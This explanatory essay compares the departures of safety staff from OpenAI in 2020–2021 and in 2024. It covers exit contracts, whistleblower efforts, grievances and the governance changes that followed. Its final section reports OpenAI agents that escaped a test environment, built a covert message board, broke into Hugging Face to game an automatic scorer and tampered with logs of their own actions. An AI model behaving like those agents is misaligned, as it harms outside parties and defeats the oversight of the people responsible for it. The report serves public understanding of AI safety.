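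### The exit contracts

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his reasons for leaving, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to give up the right to criticise it. In a passage that Willison reproduced, she wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

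*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the following weeks, quotes some of the wording. Employees promised not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises owed OpenAI for all the damage it might suffer, without limit. Another clause told employees not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers or investors. The post first interpreted this as forbidding anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, by then a former employee, thought it only stopped people from stealing those relationships, and the post conceded that he might be right.

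The documents that Vox obtained gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. But in two cases the offer expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when employees asked for more time. A week is little time to find a lawyer and decide what to do about equity that could be worth millions.

One former employee did find a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then told him it could exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional chances to sell shares in a private company. He would still own his equity, but he might never be able to sell it.

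Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald, while TIME put it at about $2 million. He was free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Within days Vox published leaked documents signed by senior executives. Gizmodo noted that these suggested Altman did know. He had signed company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

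On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to disparage the company "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo lost no vested equity by refusing to sign, though he could not have known that in April.

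### Did anyone in the 2020–2021 group sign?

Nobody in the 2020–2021 group has publicly confirmed signing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI had used these agreements since at least 2017 and the threat to equity dated from 2019, so both existed when the group left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and it listed Jack Clark and Paul Christiano among those whose position was of interest.

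At first, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticizing it. In the discussion of the post, one former employee explained why others might be holding back. OpenAI's email lifted the ban but seemingly not the duty to keep it secret, so this person asked for permission before mentioning the ban.

Piper said in the same discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released most people, since about half a dozen former employees had told her so. The exceptions she knew of were people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI also promised not to criticise them. She said these included Sutskever and "likely also Anthropic leadership".

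The evidence supports nothing stronger than "likely". Her guess is plausible because Daniela Amodei had negotiated the terms on which the group left. OpenAI's standard contract also referred to a promise not to solicit, which people about to start a company with former colleagues would have wanted to change. A mutual promise would also fit the warm tone of the December announcement. But Dario Amodei now publicly accuses OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty, so if he ever made such a promise, he no longer seems bound by it.

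Because the contracts were secret, outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet. The silence of Brown, Olah and the others after 2020 is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies knew far more about the dangers of their systems than they had to tell anyone, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not solve this. That was a fair description of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough either, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question were still legal. The signatories asked AI companies to commit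 to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise such concerns in public too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

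Any company would find the fourth principle the hardest to accept, because it lets employees judge when the other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

Seven people signed the letter by name and six anonymously. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, including all six anonymous signatories, four of whom still worked there. The only named signatory with a current job at an AI company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name, but none of the more senior people who left OpenAI that year did. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

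The signatories did not describe any dangerous incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* drew attention to this omission in its headline. The signatories may have had nothing dramatic to reveal, or their confidentiality agreements may have stopped them. The letter complained of such agreements, so sceptics and supporters could both cite the missing details in support of their views.

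### The regulator and the Senate

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. Their lawyers wrote to its chairman on 1 July on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many there were or whether they belonged to the 2024 group.

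The complaint was about OpenAI's contracts, not its models. The SEC forbids companies from hindering people who want to report possible securities law violations to the agency. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. OpenAI had already begun to change its contracts, but the lawyers cited an earlier case in which the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its wording.

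Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint. In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman to provide, within two weeks, copies of any revised agreements and the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

On 17 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "insiders' perspectives". The witnesses included Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, and William Saunders (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders had earlier answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. He told the senators that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

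His testimony was more specific than the letter. He said that weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get around its access controls and take its best models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years and doubted that OpenAI would be ready. He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact for them, and mandatory outside testing of AI systems.

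### What explains the difference?

The contracts are well documented, but OpenAI used them in both periods. They help explain why people who leave OpenAI tend to keep quiet, but they don't explain nearly as well why the 2024 group was more outspoken. The exposure of the contracts may have mattered more. Saunders went from "no comment" to signing an open letter, and in between, OpenAI released most former staff from the contracts' restrictions. It is unknown whether he signed the standard contract, but if he did, the release would be a natural explanation for the change. It cannot explain why Leike spoke out, since he published his criticism six days before the release, or why Kokotajlo did, since he had already refused to sign.

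Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, signed and later said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She said she mostly wanted to be known for keeping her agreements. In her experience, researchers hold back because of ordinary confidentiality, because AI companies can make life harder for them or their friends, and because they would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. These pressures also existed in 2020.

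Starting a new company probably did more to keep the 2020–2021 group quiet. This is an inference, since none of the founders has said that they stayed polite for business reasons. But they needed investors and wanted to hire people who still worked at OpenAI. A public quarrel could have frightened the investors, forced friends to take sides and given OpenAI a reason to make trouble for them.

The 2024 group shows a similar pattern. Sutskever and Weng, who both went on to found AI companies, left with kind words. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the harshest critics, and neither was starting a company. Leike joined a competitor, but Anthropic was already well established and did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. These are only a few people, and Sutskever's mutual agreement could explain his politeness equally well.

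Amodei has given a simpler reason. "Why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision", he asked in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, as Business Today (2026) reported. He thought each side should go and do things its own way. He said this more than five years after leaving, when the explanation also suited him as a competitor, but it fits how he behaved in 2020.

OpenAI's fame gave the 2024 group a larger audience. In December 2020 the company had one commercial product, which it sold to software developers. By 2024 ChatGPT had made the company famous, and senators wanted to hear from its former staff. The larger audience may have encouraged some of them to speak, since a complaint is more worth making when people will listen, but this is an inference.

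The audience for such warnings has since grown, and Anthropic now faces the same kind of departure. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and publicly warned that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone within a few years. His post had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). None of his equity had vested, and he said he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's valuation.

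The 2024 group also had fewer ways to be heard inside OpenAI, and they gave this as their reason for speaking out. In the "Right to Warn" letter, they complained that they could voice concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The board crisis had removed the directors most likely to listen, and Aschenbrenner says he received a warning for his memo to the board.

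A failed appeal to the board does not by itself make people go public. Amodei and his colleagues had also tried to get the directors to remove Altman, if the *New York Times*' sources are right, and they did not mention it publicly when they left. They could start again elsewhere with a team that knew how to build large language models. A governance researcher like Kokotajlo did not have that option, and he thought the race to build AGI was reckless anyway.

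## How do the two groups compare in grievances, rank and power?

| | 2020–2021 group | 2024 group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Seven at first, about a dozen by early 2021 | About twenty over the year |
| Share of relevant staff | No overall figure; three of the seven people on the main alignment team had left by August 2022 | About 14 of the 30 people working on AGI safety by August 2024, on Kokotajlo's estimate |
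| Highest rank | Vice president of research | Co-founder and chief scientist |
| Access to the board | Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, was a director | Sutskever was a director until November 2023; nobody in the group was one after that |
| Compute | About half of OpenAI's total during work on GPT-3 | Far less than the promised 20%; executives routinely refused requests for more |
| Hiring | The Amodeis recruited and managed staff but could not remove Brockman | Leike's team grew from about 20 to about 25 before management disbanded it |
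| Releasing models | No known veto | No known veto |
| Main request | Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and not work with Brockman | Leike wanted more compute and more preparation for later models |
| OpenAI's answer | Altman asked Amodei to stay but did not meet his terms | Executives refused many of the requests, then dissolved the team |
| How they left | Together, after planning it | Mostly one at a time; OpenAI dismissed two |
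| Where they went | Mostly to Anthropic | Anthropic, new AI companies, policy research and elsewhere |

The shares of staff who left are hard to compare because Kokotajlo counted everyone who worked on AGI safety, while the count of seven covers a single team.

### Rank and power

Rank is a person's place in the hierarchy. Power here means being able to get something done, or stopped, against a superior's wishes.

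Sutskever outranked Amodei by almost any measure. He had co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist and had a vote on the board, whereas Amodei had to ask for his vice presidency and never had a board vote. But Amodei won an internal fight when he and Daniela kept Brockman, another co-founder, off the language project against Altman's wishes. Sutskever and Leike's team later lost a similar fight when it could not get processors for work that OpenAI had publicly promised to support.

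OpenAI needed Amodei's people for what it was about to build and sell. In the podcast transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Ben Mann, one of the GPT-3 engineers who left with Amodei, says he gave Microsoft demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars. He says he later moved GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems so that Microsoft could run it.

They were also used to working together. Daniela Amodei said in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026) that she and Dario had managed all five of their co-founders at OpenAI, and that most of the five had reported to both of them. Some of the friendships were much older than the company. She had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, and Brown and McCandlish had been roommates. If Dario Amodei left, OpenAI could expect to lose people at several levels of a working research group.

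Investors were willing to fund the people who left OpenAI in 2020–2021 to found Anthropic. The company had raised $124 million by May 2021, according to an announcement that Matuschak lists. Amodei told Kantrowitz, in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that Anthropic's early pitch was that it knew how to make models better than others did. He said that if it could do for $100 million what cost others a billion, its shortage of money was a "temporary defect".

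Amodei's half of the compute is weaker evidence of his power than it looks. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen still counted as large-scale. Many researchers doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all supported him. He got the chips because his superiors agreed with him, so we can't tell from this what would have happened if they had disagreed.

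They did disagree about what to do with the result. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to build the larger model quickly but not release it right away. Some who left felt that Altman had decided on both the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting dissenters believe they still had a say. This is their side of the story, and Amodei has said he helped sell access to GPT-3. Still, their account fits his later argument that training a model does not give anyone control over its release.

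His people were not irreplaceable either. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after they left, and GPT-4 a few months later. Sutskever and Radford had stayed, and the new alignment team could build on much of the old team's work. Losing the group probably slowed OpenAI and certainly gave it a competitor, but the company kept building better models.

Sutskever ended up with less power for his rank than anyone else in either group. His power was greatest on 17 November 2023, when his vote removed Altman and, Kahn reports, the board chose him to break the news. He lost that power when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He kept the title of chief scientist for another six months but, if Kahn's sources are right, had no part in his own team's work.

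Leike's weakness is less obvious because the company had also used his skills. OODA Loop notes that he was involved in developing InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Goldman makes a similar point about the whole field, writing that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers who were worried about AGI.

But OpenAI already had those methods by 2024, and many people on other teams could apply them. Leike's team was working on problems that would matter most with later systems, so management could refuse it processors without delaying any product, at least in the short run. Schulman did not share Leike's complaint, which fits this explanation because the company used his post-training work every day, though he was describing a later period.

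Leike had a written promise of compute. Amodei mostly lacked written promises, except for Altman's 2019 email to the board about Amodei's promotion and publicity. The email concerned something fairly petty, but it named the person who would benefit and went to the only people who could dismiss Altman. The compute pledge was far more important, but it had no clear schedule or recipient, and OpenAI later denied that it had ever committed the compute to the Superalignment team.

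So OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute gave Leike little bargaining power. He could not make the company provide the compute while he worked there, though he embarrassed it by resigning.

### Which grievances did they share?

The next table gives the earliest evidence for each complaint.

| Grievance | 2020–2021 group | 2024 group |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the leaders | Amodei's notes on Altman, by 2020 | Sutskever's memo, 2023; Kokotajlo, May 2024 |
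| Commercial pressure | Amodei's memo, late 2020 | Leike's posts, May 2024 |
| Personal authority and credit | Altman's email to the board, November 2019 | Little sign of it, apart from Sutskever's reduced role in October 2023 |
| A broken promise | Altman's conflicting assurances of 2018, which people recalled later | The compute pledge of July 2023 |
| Who would control AGI | Amodei's email against selling it to governments, December 2017 | Kokotajlo's worry that Altman and Brockman were "consolidating power", August 2024 |
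| Security against theft | None known | Aschenbrenner's memo to the board |
| Readiness for AGI | None known from the time | Kokotajlo, August 2024; Brundage, October 2024 |

Both groups distrusted Altman, but for different reasons. Amodei's examples are mostly about how Altman treated his executives: who reported to whom, who had said what, and which customers would get GPT-3. Kokotajlo was more junior and had fewer dealings with him. He doubted that the leaders would handle AGI responsibly, and he came to doubt the company's public statements. Goldman reports that in August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith".

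The two groups' grievances are most alike on commercial pressure. Mann said that "when push came to shove", he and the others felt safety was not OpenAI's top priority, which is very similar to Leike's complaint about shiny products. Mann also recalled Altman saying the company had three "tribes", for safety, research and startup work, which had to keep each other in check. Mann thought this was the wrong approach because making AGI safe was supposed to be the whole company's mission, not one faction's interest.

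Altman's picture is defensible, since any company that does research and sells products has people with different aims, and a chief executive has to balance them. But someone who joined because of the Charter could easily hear it as a demotion of safety from the organisation's purpose to one of three interests inside it.

Commercial pressure had grown a great deal by 2024. Amodei's group left a company with one commercial product. In the months before Goldman's article, OpenAI had hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to lead strategic initiatives. The 2020–2021 group had also helped create the business it was uneasy about, for example through Mann's demonstrations, while most of the safety staff who left in 2024 had joined after that business existed.

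Grievances about authority and credit are prominent only in the 2020–2021 exits, perhaps partly because the sources differ. Accounts of the quarrels of 2016 to 2020 come largely from executives and colleagues, many of them on opposing sides, whom reporters interviewed years later. Accounts of the 2024 exits come largely from the leavers' own posts and interviews, and people rarely mention wanting more credit when they announce that they are leaving.

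There are hints of similar quarrels in the later period. Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, had a dispute over authority with Altman, complaining in a 2023 memo about how Altman had handled him and Pachocki, who later took Sutskever's job. But Leike's and Kokotajlo's complaints make sense without such a rivalry, since neither is known to have asked for a bigger job.

The broken promise is the best-documented grievance because OpenAI published the pledge, although readers can argue about what it meant. The 2018 promises were made in private conversations, so the case against Altman depends on whose recollection one believes.

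Timing probably explains the concerns about theft and readiness. By 2024 OpenAI's models were worth stealing, and some of its staff thought AGI was a few years away. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that his group's work on scaling in 2019 and 2020 first made them realise that AI would probably have serious consequences for national security. Apart from his objection in 2017 to selling AGI to governments, there is little evidence from those years that national security concerns led to the split.

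### Hindsight and shared witnesses

Some of the resemblance may come from how the earlier group described its grievances years after leaving. Leike published his complaint in May 2024, and Mann gave his very similar explanation in July 2025. Amodei's strongest statements about dishonesty date from 2025 and 2026. By then the board had accused Altman of not being candid and Kokotajlo had talked about losing trust, so anyone explaining an old dispute with OpenAI could describe it in terms that were already familiar.

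The earliest statements about the 2020–2021 exits sound different. The 2021 press report that Matuschak quotes attributed the exits to differences over direction after Microsoft's investment. In its announcement that May, Anthropic said its goal was research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. The announcement shows that the founders cared about reliability but gives little hint that they thought OpenAI's leaders were dishonest, though a new company raising money had good reason not to mention that.

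Anthropic's founders still give slightly different accounts of why they left. Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience in 2026 that they were "running towards something, versus running away from something". Her brother Dario spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior" that same year in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Both accounts can be true, but his is much closer to Kokotajlo's than hers is, so the two exits look less alike to anyone who has heard only hers.

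A few people also supplied or shaped the evidence on both groups. Sutskever's memo covered Altman's dealings with Dario Amodei as well as the events of 2023. It also accused Altman of setting Daniela Amodei against Mira Murati, and Sutskever testified that Murati told him this. Murati, one of the main sources for the case against Altman, was also part of the management that, by Kahn's account, repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

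When Sutskever testified in October 2025, he still had a financial stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. This would give him a reason to go easy on OpenAI. But he had written the memo two years earlier, when he wanted the board to dismiss Altman and so had the opposite incentive.

Leike and Schulman both went to work at Anthropic, so people from the two groups have had many chances to compare their views. That is not improper, but it makes their later agreement less informative than agreement between strangers.

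Amodei's 2020 memo and Leike's 2024 posts are the most reliable evidence because they were written at the time. Based on them, it is fairly safe to say that both groups objected to OpenAI's commercial priorities. Both groups probably distrusted Altman too, but for the 2020–2021 group the evidence relies more on memory and on notes by Amodei that are known only from later descriptions.

### Does "safety exodus" fit?

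People often call both departures a safety exodus, which implies that those who left worked on safety, left over safety concerns, and made up a large part of the safety staff.

The broadest claim about the 2020–2021 group comes from Lenny's Newsletter, which advertised Mann's interview as the story of leaving "with the entire safety team". That is wrong, since most of the alignment team, led by Christiano, stayed at OpenAI. Mann himself said only that the group was "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI", which is roughly right if it includes Christiano, who left but did not go to Anthropic.

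About half of the people who left in 2020–2021 mainly built models. Daniela Amodei would object to distinguishing them from safety staff, since she told Stanford students that all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked on a mixture of capabilities, safety and policy. Her brother Dario has argued for years that safety research and model building can't be separated. If they are right, the label "safety staff" fits the group better than their job titles suggest, but it also fits many people who stayed at OpenAI.

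Safety only loosely describes why the Amodeis left. Dario Amodei has said that he would not have left over safety disagreements alone, although Business Today presented his Bloomberg interview as explaining how concerns about AI safety and governance led him to found Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* describes the Amodeis as leaving over differences on how to run an AI startup, given the technology's pace and potential risks. This description is clumsier but better, because it can include the fights over authority.

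The 2024 group fits the label "safety exodus" better than the earlier group because nearly all of its members worked on safety or policy. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, almost half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by late August. That share is large enough to call an exodus, even though they left over several months and without a joint plan.

The 2024 departures had varied reasons, not all of them about safety. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Schulman denied that he left over a lack of support for alignment, and Weng made no complaint. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company. Brundage mostly wanted independence. Among those who gave reasons, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders most clearly left because they had lost confidence in how OpenAI was handling the risks, and Ngo had milder doubts of the same kind.

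Others may have agreed with them privately. According to OODA Loop, a person from the Superalignment team said that denied requests for compute were among the reasons several members resigned in May. Kokotajlo suspected that most of the departures reflected worries like his, and told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". But he was partly guessing, since many of those colleagues had said little or nothing about why they left.

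"Breakaway" more accurately describes the 2020 departures, when a group of managers, engineers and safety researchers left to build the same kind of technology under their own control. "Safety exodus" fairly describes who left in 2024, but it doesn't explain why each of them left.

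## What did OpenAI change after the 2024 exits?

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike published his reasons for leaving, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safety procedures. OpenAI announced the committee in the same post as the start of training for its next leading model, and did not present it as an answer to Leike.

OpenAI has changed a great deal since then, and it is tempting to credit the people who left. The reasons that OpenAI or others gave at the time mostly point elsewhere:

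| Date | Change | Documented cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Board creates the Safety and Security Committee | None given; it closely followed the exits of Sutskever and Leike |
| September 2024 | Altman leaves the committee | The committee's own review |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team ends | Announced with Brundage's resignation |
| October 2025 | Safety conditions in the restructuring | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
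| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team ends | Internal reorganisation |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Californian and European law |
| August 2026 | Training pause, stricter monitoring and isolation | The Hugging Face intrusion and a new model's hacking ability |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins the board | His view that the danger had become acute |
| September 2026 | Second pause | A model's escape from its training environment |
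| September 2026 | Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns of OpenAI's own researchers |
| November 2026 | New rules from training to release | The Hugging Face intrusion |

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee's first directors were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five managers joined them, including Schulman and Weng, who both left the company later that year. An employee who thought Altman was rushing a model out would therefore have had to complain to a committee that included him.

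In September 2024, the committee finished its review and recommended independent oversight. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said they could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

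Leike's team never had that power. But the committee normally gets involved late. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. Its members have to notice a bad decision before they can stop it, and they depend on the company for most of their information.

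The exits of Sutskever and Leike that month probably influenced the timing, though this is an inference. OpenAI was also about to train a more powerful model, which gave it other reasons to want such a committee.

### Three safety teams

The Preparedness team continued after the 2024 exits, but its leadership kept changing. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later led the work, then moved to recruiting in 2025. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. No documented evidence connects these moves to the group that left in 2024.

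OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and spread the team's work and people across the company. Brundage announced the team's end together with his resignation. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs at the company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Rosie Campbell, who left soon after Brundage, later testified that the team had worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability.

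OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, led it and was supposed to help the whole company stay true to its mission. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team too and reassigned its handful of members. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation. Achiam became chief futurist, the title he held when he testified in Musk's lawsuit that May (The American Bazaar, 2026).

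Counting the Superalignment team, OpenAI had now dissolved three groups concerned with the long term in less than two years. It could reasonably defend each decision, but together they would make a sensible recruit doubt that a team with a long-term task would last long enough to finish it.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would own shares in it but would no longer control it.

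Twelve former employees opposed the plan, and in April 2025 they asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit as friends of the court, meaning outsiders who offer a judge relevant information. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo and Campbell, as well as Jacob Hilton, who had defended the company in 2022. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI had used this structure to recruit people who cared about safety.

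The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general could have sued to block the plan, a power the former employees, who could only argue against it, did not have. The documented cause is outside pressure, some of which came from people in the 2024 group.

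The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model. Its chairman may attend the business's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.

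The committee could already delay releases, a power it had held for a year, and OpenAI had put its mission ahead of investors' returns since 2019. But until then the company could have changed the committee's powers whenever it liked, and now it had made commitments to two public officials who could take it to court. The arrangement's weakness was that nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

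Legislators also added requirements. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The company itself cited the law as its reason for publishing the framework.

### The trial of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," SecurityWeek reported. Safety came up anyway because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

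Campbell testified as their witness on 7 May. She said the company's focus had shifted from research toward products while she worked there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the work that her team and the Superalignment team had done.

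OpenAI's lawyers asked her about compute. She agreed that commercial products needed enormous amounts of it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her position is weak here because the Charter commits OpenAI to being at the front of the field, and nobody has found a cheap way to stay there. One could argue that the Charter is wrong about that, but it is hard to hold OpenAI to the Charter while rejecting the strategy it sets out.

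The jury then watched a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had removed Altman. She said the board's concerns included complaints from senior managers, Altman's lies and his resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had also come to doubt that the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

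David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is sensible, but it depends on the assumption being true. Sutskever had made a similar accusation in his memo and had admitted he never checked it.

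Altman answered on 12 May that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build powerful AI safely, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He also attacked Musk's motives. According to Bloomberg Government, he recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to control of OpenAI if Musk died, Musk said control should perhaps pass to his children.

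Achiam's testimony helped OpenAI here. He described a tense staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared another company would build it first and misuse it. Achiam said he told Musk that the timeline was rushed. If he remembered correctly, this was years before Musk sued in the name of OpenAI's original purpose.

The jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May, and dismissed his claims, as OPB reported. She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray the charity. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had neglected safety, and the judgment didn't require the company to change how it handles safety.

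### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI made its largest safety changes after an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online.

To measure how well the agents could hack, OpenAI gave them a set of exercises, a few of which may have been impossible, and a lot of computing time. The agents turned an internal file-sharing service into a message board and used the same service to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined what the agents did and why. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

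The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the exercises properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tampered with logs of their own actions.

OpenAI was very late to notice its own agents' part in the attack. The file-sharing service broke down on 4 July, and staff began handling this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The same day, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how it had paused internal access to a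 different long-running model because staff saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and could read the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

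The auditors had only six days, and OpenAI decided what they could look at. Still, Leike had said in 2023 that he wanted independent auditors because his own team was part of the company, and three years later OpenAI let some in, after an intrusion that was already public.

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes: the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

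OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level, the framework's highest, until it had specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, July 2026). The promise was voluntary, although European law requires leading AI companies to adopt some policy of this kind.

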